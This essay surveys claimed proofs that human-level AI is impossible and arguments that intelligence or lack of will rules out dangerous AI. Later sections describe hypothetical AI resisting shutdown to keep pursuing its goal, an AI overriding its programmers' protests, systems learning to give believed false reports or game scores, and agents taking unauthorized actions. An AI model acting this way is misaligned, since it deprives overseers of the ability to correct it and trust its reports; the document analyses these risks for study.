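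For agents, the formula applies best to mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database. In the example with a 1 per cent chance of slipping, suppose one slip in a hundred is irreversible. The agent would then have an even chance of making an irreversible mistake within about 7,300 steps, however good it was at repairing the others. Keeping backups, or having a person approve dangerous actions, would reduce that risk without making the model more accurate.

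The limit on computing per token applies to a model that has to answer at once, without writing out intermediate steps or using tools. Some tasks are infeasible however many intermediate steps the model writes. The Tower of Hanoi with 100 disks takes about 10³⁰ moves, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion moves a second, whether a language model, a person or an ordinary program chose the moves.

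## Two claimed proofs that human-level AI is impossible

Sikka and Sikka's theorem is about what a finished language model can compute. Two other arguments are about whether anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, whatever its design. One relies on a theorem about how long it takes to learn from examples, and the other on the mathematics of complex systems, such as organisms and turbulent fluids.

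### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that they have formally proved that creating human-like or human-level thinking is intractable. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, but they deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time. They expect any AI system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy" at best, and they worry that psychologists who treat such systems as models of the mind will get a distorted picture of people.

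Their thought experiment involves a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can keep collecting examples of what people do in different situations. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A* of at most *K* bits for which:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

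Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from *B* is in *B*ₛ. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be tiny, and it can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in every situation, a program that gets 1.1 per cent of situations right passes. The learning method only has to find such a program with a probability that meets the same kind of minimum.

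Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that even this is too hard. Someone provides a source of examples, each a string of *n* bits labeled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems whose answers are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

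Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method examples from the unknown source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

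The method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance within a reasonable number of attempts if a perfect program exists, and it cannot find one if no short program beats chance. Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve Hirahara's problem quickly. Since that is presumably impossible, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning might be feasible for very simple situations, but they say the computation required becomes astronomical as situations get more complex. If the work doubled with every extra bit, a situation that took 300 bits to describe, or about 40 characters of text, would need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. They conclude that today's AI systems must be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however impressive they look, and that anyone who finds them human-like has not tested them hard enough.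 They extend this to systems that cover only language, reasoning or perception. They also argue that building the parts of a mind separately would not avoid the theorem, because a fast way to build and combine the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole.

### Arbitrary behaviour and human behaviour

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Hirahara's problem is hard because the examples can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. Step 1 gives such examples to Ingenia's method, so the proof works only if the method can learn all of these patterns. But the method is meant to learn only human behaviour. It could do that well and still fail on Hirahara's examples. Step 4 would then give wrong answers, and there would be no contradiction.

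The gap is easy to miss because van Rooij and colleagues use the letter *D* in two ways. When they describe the task in words, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the appendix that contains the full proof, the method has to learn "regardless of the distribution", so *D* can be any distribution. Guerzhoy says they have proved that some patterns are quick to compute but not quick to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. One likely example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that seeing a million inputs and outputs does not help anyone predict the next output. If human speech followed such a function, nobody could learn to imitate it.

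The argument would also rule out tasks that computers already do. Guerzhoy points out that the proof would work equally well if we replaced "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that neural networks have learned to classify. It would also work for deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which takes one line of code. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows strings of nonsense that no person would produce.

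The mismatch is easy to see because the theorem sets such a low standard. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in each situation. Suppose that sitting still is one of those 10 in a tenth of all situations. A program that always sits still is then right 10 per cent of the time, ten times as often as chance, and Ingenia can write it without collecting any data. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out a result that can be achieved by sitting still. Language models do far better than that program. Even thousands of words into a text, they choose a plausible next word much more often than someone picking words at random from a dictionary. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless maintain that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's standard.

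More generally, such a proof cannot apply to one fixed pattern of behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program for human behaviour exists, so a "method" that ignored the data and printed that program would solve Ingenia's problem at once. An engineer who does not know the program could not use this method, but the theorem is supposed to cover every possible method. For this reason, complexity theorists call families of problems intractable, not individual ones. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability, the problem of finding values that meet a list of logical conditions. It is NP-complete in general (NP-hard, with answers that are quick to check), but it is easy if no condition mentions more than two variables.

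### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy thinks that a proof that learning human behaviour is infeasible would have to overcome several obstacles, though he does not claim that it is feasible. The first obstacle is defining "human-like" mathematically. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people react to have the regularities of natural images. A proof would have to describe this structure precisely enough to show that learning remains hard despite it, and no one has such a description.

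Someone might instead look for a hard problem within human behaviour. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including one that encrypts a message with a secret random key. No learner could predict the encrypted text without the key, but neither could another person, so this is no reason to call the learner less than human. Learning may also become much easier if the data include the steps of a procedure as well as its result. Guerzhoy adds that if the data contained computer code for every procedure people carry out, the learning problem would probably be tractable.

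A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. Networks designed for images learn from photographs fairly easily because their built-in preferences suit photographs. There may be a bias that suits human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy allows that we may never find one, but says nobody has proved that we won't.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the theorem gives a minimum for the real difficulty, because real engineers have messy data and so face a harder problem than Ingenia does. Guerzhoy answers that Ingenia's task is easier in some ways, including its perfect data, but harder in another, because Ingenia has to be able to learn every pattern that a computer can generate quickly.

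Even a sound version of the theorem would concern imitation more than ability. A program passes only if it does what a person might do, so a brilliant chess move that no person would consider counts as a failure. Van Rooij and colleagues write "human-like or -level" as if the two went together, but a machine could match people at most cognitive tasks while behaving quite unlike them.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticise people who call AGI inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it is. However, van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who claims AGI is inevitable must prove that a fast method exists, and few successful predictions about technology have met that standard. AGI could also be likely without being inevitable.

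### Hard in theory, easy in practice

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a similar 1992 theorem about neural networks by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest. For a network with only two hidden units and one output unit, it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the connections classifies every example in a given labelled set correctly. Developers now routinely train networks with billions of connections because they don't need a perfect fit, they can use a larger network than strictly necessary, and their data are not the worst case. The theorem does mean that we cannot assume training will succeed just because a good setting exists, but, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* notes, it does not mean that every practical instance is hard.

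This gap between theory and practice also appears outside neural networks. The P versus NP problem is, roughly, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if the answer were yes, while encryption remains unbroken. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. That is too strong, because encryption works only if some problems are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. An argument that human behaviour is hard to learn would have to show that it resembles those problems.

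Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), considers how people came to exist. If thought is physical, then a physical process has already produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. We cannot dismiss the second possibility outright, because we would not be here to notice if it hadn't happened. Evolution did not have to copy anyone's behaviour, so it did not solve Ingenia's problem. But van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly create human-level minds by any route, and evolution is evidence against that broader conclusion.

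### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith set out the second argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They restated it in October 2026, as Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. In outline, it runs like this:

1. Human minds, and the environments they deal with, are complex systems.
2. Mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems.
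3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer will ever have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can describe. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, responds differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They say faster computers would not help, because we lack a model for them to run. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so their argument does not depend on souls or non-physical thought.

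The most mathematical part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average for one case over a long time equals the average over many cases. To show how the two can differ, they borrow a gamble from Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor is:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

This looks like a gain of 5 per cent a round. But over a long time, a player wins about as often as they lose, so their wealth changes by a typical factor per round of:

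√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

That is a loss of about 5 per cent. For players who start with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, yet three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. A few players with enormous winnings account for the difference.

A machine learning system can reliably estimate its future errors from its errors on past examples only if the future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the distribution changes in a non-ergodic process, so an excellent test result "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They believe that human behaviour and its surroundings are always non-ergodic, and that nobody can therefore collect adequate training data.

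### Predicting non-ergodic processes

The gamble does not support that conclusion, because it is easy to model. The odds and multipliers are the same in every round, so a program could learn them by watching a few hundred rounds. It could then work out that a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each time will typically gain about 0.6 per cent a round instead of losing 5 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say that it doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But if some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn, real complex systems must be hard for some reason other than non-ergodicity.

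An even simpler process also shows that a non-ergodic process can be predictable. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one with two heads and the other with two tails, and flips it forever. The long-run share of heads is either 1 or 0, while the average over many such experiments is a half, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone who has seen one flip can predict all the others. Flips of an ordinary coin are ergodic, but nobody can predict the next one.

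A process can also keep changing and still be predictable enough to act on. A price that goes up or down by $1 each day at random has no stable long-run average, and it eventually moves outside any range it has been in before. Yet a program that predicts the price will stay the same is never wrong by more than $1 about tomorrow. Its typical error grows to about $10 for a forecast 100 days ahead, but an agent that can check the price every day may not need to forecast that far.

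Changes in the world can still mislead a learner. A model trained on airline bookings up to 2019 would have been badly wrong about April 2020, as were the airlines' managers, who had also learned from the past. People recovered by noticing what had happened and changing their plans. Whether a machine can do the same depends on how it learns, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't settle the question, because people have no guarantee either.

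Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. They therefore accept that a physical object can cope with a changing world even though nobody has a mathematical model of that world. Non-ergodicity alone therefore cannot be what prevents intelligence, and they need a further reason why brains can cope with such a world and computers cannot.

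### Universal approximation and brain simulation

A common reply to these claimed proofs cites the universal approximation theorem, two well-known versions of which were proved in 1989. It shows that a neural network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function as closely as we like over a bounded region, if the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network can imitate it.

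Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It covers a fixed function over a bounded region, while situations keep arising in the natural world that fall outside any region fixed in advance. It also assumes that there is a stable function to learn, which they doubt is true of human behaviour.

They are right about training, as Blum and Rivest's result also suggests. Guerzhoy thinks universal approximation moves the debate from what networks can represent to what they can learn. The other two answers are weaker, because a fixed function can produce changing behaviour. The rule "predict the average of the last ten readings" never changes, but its predictions rise and fall with the readings. A language model likewise responds to the whole conversation, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently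 in different contexts.

Another reply appeals to physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, though the computer may have to be a quantum one. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it and do whatever it does.

Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings it exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all that. These are good reasons not to expect an atom-by-atom copy of anyone's brain. But people who appeal to physics usually argue only that no law of nature forbids AGI, and Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the brain would be uncomputable if we had the right equations.

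Their last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. The same is true of the original brain. An exact simulation of a competent engineer would be just as good at engineering, even though it would be no better than the engineer at forecasting next year's news. If small errors made the simulation diverge from the original, it would not reliably predict what that engineer will do, but it could still be an intelligent engineer who made different choices.

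### Benchmark scores and new problems

Landgrebe and Smith dispute the common view that AGI is coming because AI systems keep improving on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They argue that many of the scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in published software, and on which the best systems scored nearly 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a sign of contamination, which means that test answers have got into the training data.

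Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models had scored over 70 per cent on the older test. SWE-bench Pro draws partly on private code to limit contamination, but Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks are also longer and harder, which explains some of the gap. They also cite a study in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and some commercial models could guess the missing text, which suggests they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies, which they also cite, found no method that reliably detects contamination in all cases. Their last example is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. Some developers tested many versions there privately and published only the best result.

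Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being good once people make it a target. They are right to distrust a high score on an old public test. But some of the faulty tests in OpenAI's audit rejected correct solutions, which would have lowered the scores. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that a broken test doesn't show that the ability is missing, and that models are still improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination. They blame AI-written code for high error rates and costly outages, but add in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

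They also predict that tests using new material, kept out of the training data and continually renewed, will show that machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". Read literally, this was already false, because most long sentences that people type into a chatbot have never appeared anywhere before, and the chatbot usually gives a sensible answer.

A more generous reading is that machines cannot solve problems that are new in substance. Open problems in mathematics test this well, because no answer exists to leak into the training data. Six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith's paper, Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He guided the work, but a leaked answer cannot explain Claude's contribution.

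Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a logic system with strict rules, and that they never doubted machines could do well there. The Riemann proof is consistent with that answer. It undermines the claim that good results come from leaked answers, but it is not evidence about how machines cope with unpredictable people and places.

Conversation is closer to what Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, and they regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Their 2022 book said it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport (2023) reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* and thought, by July 2023, that ChatGPT arguably did this. He did not think it understood what it was saying, and he expected AGI to need methods besides statistical learning.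 But the book had said the data for appropriate responses were out of reach, whether or not the system understood them.

### Does a machine have to model the brain?

The book says that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of "the human neurocognitive system". Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, thinks this is the wrong goal. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how something works in detail, from simulation, which need only produce the same results. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods. He says that AI researchers mostly want the results, and that there is no generic brain to emulate anyway. People's abilities vary, and a machine would only have to fall within the human range.

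He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. People have built many things without copying nature or fully modelling them. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, which engineers know how to build. Their 2026 paper extends the term to all organisms and all of inanimate nature. If complex systems could not be usefully modelled, most engineering would be impossible.

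They accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and say that language models, for example, are partial models that can get most syntax right. But they argue that partial models are not good enough. In the book, they ask for a kind of reliability in self-driving cars that only mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport replies that human drivers do not have it, and that an important question is whether the cars would have fewer serious accidents in total. They also complain in the book that a machine might respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or miss a pun, but people do both.

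Rapaport thinks partial models may even be necessary. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that a model has to leave things out, because anyone trying to take everything into account would be unable to act. A hot-air balloon pilot, for instance, needs to know about temperature and pressure, but would find the position of every atom a distraction.

Landgrebe and Smith reply in the book that the results of an approximate model "deviate exponentially from reality". That can happen when a model runs for a long time without new information. A driver who closed her eyes and steered from memory would soon be off the road, however well she knew it. With her eyes open, she corrects small errors before they grow, and a machine with a camera can do the same. Finding out how good its partial model has to be requires testing, and Rapaport does not claim to know.

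Rapaport also questions the claim that complex systems are beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say that such systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model" and that no "existing" form of mathematics can model the central nervous system. Both phrases refer to current mathematics. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that no future mathematics could do better, and they do not. They say that better mathematics would take a discovery more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled one out. Rapaport points out that physicists before Newton might have been just as pessimistic. The experts on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite also disagree with them, describing such systems as "algorithmic".

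Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. When the Patent Office rejected Joseph Newman's generator, it could cite a law of nature that his claim contradicted and that no machine had ever broken. But Landgrebe and Smith cannot name a law that forbids general intelligence, which billions of brains already have, and can only say that nobody knows how to build it.

### Where the decisive assumptions lie

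Van Rooij and colleagues start from a sound theorem but misapply it. Their argument depends on the assumption that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest pattern a computer can quickly generate, which they introduce by switching between the two meanings of *D*. Guerzhoy credits them with writing the argument out formally, which allowed him to find exactly where the meaning changes.

Landgrebe and Smith don't derive their conclusion from a theorem, so nobody can check their argument in the same way. Their argument depends on what "adequately" means. If an adequate model must predict a complex system exactly, they are probably right that nobody will ever have one for a human being. But people are intelligent without such a model, so a machine could be too. If an adequate model only has to be good enough to act on, AGI might well require one, but neither ergodic theory nor the faults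 in benchmarks show that it can't be built.

The two arguments also differ on training data. Van Rooij and colleagues give Ingenia perfect samples from a fixed distribution of human behaviour and conclude that learning would still take too long. Landgrebe and Smith deny that any such distribution exists. Someone could accept both arguments, since van Rooij and colleagues grant the perfect data only for the sake of argument. But a learner that did slightly better than chance at human behaviour in complex situations would contradict van Rooij and colleagues, whereas Landgrebe and Smith can always reply that the next situation will be different.

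## Definitions of intelligence and will that exclude dangerous AI

Landgrebe and Smith's case depended on what counts as an "adequate" model. Several well-known arguments about dangerous AI also depend on the meaning of a single word. Their proponents accept, at least for the sake of argument, that somebody could build a very capable machine, but argue that a truly intelligent machine would not do anything monstrous, that a machine has no will and so cannot turn on anyone, or that AI is only a tool.

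### Foolish goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the argument about intelligence in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He describes stories in which an AI follows an instruction too literally, such as one that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or one that was told to make paper clips and turns everything into them, including people. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because the AI has to be brilliant enough to rewire brains and foolish enough to misunderstand a simple request. He says that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", as is working out what a speaker means, rather than an extra that engineers might forget to add. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system that pursued one goal and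 ignored all others would be "artificially stupid".

Loosemore (2014) tried to turn this intuition into a logical contradiction in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is an AI that has to maximise human happiness, decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip and carries on when its programmers protest. If it is superintelligent, it must know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it had to cut its searches short. Yet it treats its conclusion as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks no coherent system could tolerate this contradiction, and that the AI would notice it and redesign itself, so even the worst-designed AI of this kind would make itself safe.

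But the nanny could be mistaken in two ways. It could be wrong about what the drip does to people, and a superintelligence would allow for that. Or it could be right about the drip while its programmers wanted something else. The programmers would consider that a mistake, but the nanny would agree only if its goal were to do what they meant. A tax adviser can likewise know exactly what the legislators intended and still recommend the loophole.

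Loosemore suggests adding code that checks each plan against the programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire their brains before checking. A strict rule to ask first would stop the nanny if it worked. But a developer has to build that rule, because the nanny wouldn't get it just from being good at planning.

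Pinker and Loosemore were right to expect that capable systems would understand ordinary requests. Loosemore predicted that these systems would weigh many loose constraints at once, as neural networks do, instead of reasoning rigidly from axioms. He cited the roughly seven billion people alive as working examples of this design. But people also undermine his argument, because some tyrants and murderers understood what their victims wanted, which shows that intelligence doesn't rule out monstrous goals.

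Pinker argues that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", so a clever machine need not want power and could be as altruistic as the shmoos, cartoon creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat. His *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats the point. But if goals are separate from intelligence, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. His better argument is that nobody would give a machine so much control without testing it. This argument predicts what developers will do and how much their tests will reveal, so evidence can count for or against it.

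### The orthogonality thesis

The standard name for the claim that intelligence and goals are separate is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

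Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

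Bostrom relies on a definition as much as Pinker does. The two definitions have different uses, and neither is wrong. Bostrom chose his to predict what powerful systems would do. A machine that can plan better than anyone, and whose only goal is to count sand, is just as powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent.

The orthogonality thesis is also much weaker than people sometimes assume. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be difficult in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then proceeding as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair when people do this, because the thesis counters the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be good but doesn't show how likely one is to be bad.

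Bostrom adds a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to argue that many goals would be dangerous. An agent will usually be more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal and acquires more resources. A machine whose goal is to count grains of sand would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it did not hate them, because it could not count any more sand once it was off.

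### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn the complaint about definitions against the people who warn of danger. They set out the case for risk like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity.

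They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the full range of human thinking and more, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, so a machine that far exceeded people at everything should be able to do so too. If the premises use "intelligence" in two different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

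Müller and Cannon argue that an AI intelligent only in the instrumental sense would not be dangerous. A chess program deals only with the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realise that it needs electricity. They find it arbitrary to suppose that an advanced Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

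Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider any thought a person can without accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the Moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that something matters more than winning is also false, and a clever program would reject it.

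The program could also reflect on whether to change its goal, but its present goal is the only standard it has for comparing the old goal with a new one. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always to keep that goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI offers a deal. If the paperclip machine agrees to care about ecosystems instead, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The machine agrees to change its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

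Häggström's reply answers the charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning, because a single broad ability can serve in both premises. But it does not show that real machines would guard their goals so carefully. Müller and Cannon point out that people do revise their goals, which Häggström attributes to people not knowing clearly what their goals are. An AI trained on human text might be just as unclear about its own goals, and so might change them on reflection, though not necessarily for the better.

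Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, and say they could be wrong about the argument for existential risk.

### Moral facts that motivate

Some views in moral philosophy would make intelligence a protection. Häggström lists three that would have to be true together:

1. Moral realism: there are objective moral facts.
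2. Moral cognitivism, in his sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what those facts are.
3. Moral internalism: any such agent that knows the facts will act on them.

Häggström doubts this combination but does not rule it out. He admits that his reply about paperclips partly assumes what it should prove, namely that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind. He therefore thinks the possibility of this combination lowers the risk without removing it, and he puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within 100 years at around 10 per cent.

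Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent did the same for internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

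Dung argues that even the strong form of internalism gives no protection. A strong internalist accepts that a professor could write excellent books on ethics and feel no urge to act on them, but says that such a professor is not making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the strong internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This reclassifies the counterexample, as the philosophy student did when he struck Socrates off the list of men. To protect anyone, internalism would have to claim that no machine can become very good at planning without also coming to care about morality.

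Some evidence supports a claim of that kind. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features depend on each other, and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If Railton is right, capable systems would tend to acquire moral abilities by default. Dung answers that having a moral ability is different from wanting to use it. He also points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at maximising almost any score. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles forever instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether developers could train much broader abilities with equally arbitrary scores.

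A superintelligence that always did what was right might still kill us. Suppose the moral facts require maximizing pleasure. Human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine would have reason to convert them into something more efficient. Häggström quotes Bostrom's suggested compromise, which is to keep the Milky Way for people and convert the rest of the accessible universe.

### Real and as-if intentions

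In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), the philosopher John Searle wrote that computers literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He thought that engineers design computers to behave as if they had a psychology, but that they no more want anything than a "thirsty" lawn wants water. Searle argued that a malicious machine would need real malice, that real malice requires consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. He concluded that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us are "not a real danger". Arthur Samuel had also denied that machines have a will.

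Searle applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He said it did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of the board or of anything else. Even if he was right, its moves were good enough to beat Kasparov. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue directs a robotic knight that can crush people. That person needs to know which moves the computer tends to make and how good they are, and can decide later whether it counts as a chess player.

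Machines have already done serious damage without malice. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. In a July 2026 incident that METR examined, AI agents took actions nobody had authorized. Invasive species also drive other species to extinction without malice.

MIRI quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on how this can happen. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. A program controlling Pinker's dam would need no intentions either to flood the town downstream or to protect it. If its only objective is to keep the water level steady and a storm brings in 900 cubic metres of water a second, it releases 900, though anything above 600 floods the town. If the objective also included the town, the program could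 release 600 and let the level of a ten-square-kilometre reservoir rise by about 11 centimetres an hour.

Deception and power-seeking do not require intent either. Orchids have no intentions, but some deceive male bees by resembling females, and the males spread the orchids' pollen when they try to mate with them. If training rewards an AI system whenever people believe its reports, the system may come to produce false reports that people believe. If staying switched on helps a system reach its objective, its planning may favour actions that keep it on.

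Searle's argument would be stronger if machines needed consciousness to plan as well as people do. MIRI accepts that nobody can rule this out. But if it were true, unconscious machines would plan worse than people, and tests could detect the difference. Searle grants that machines can behave as if they had goals, and his claim is about whether this behaviour counts as really having goals.

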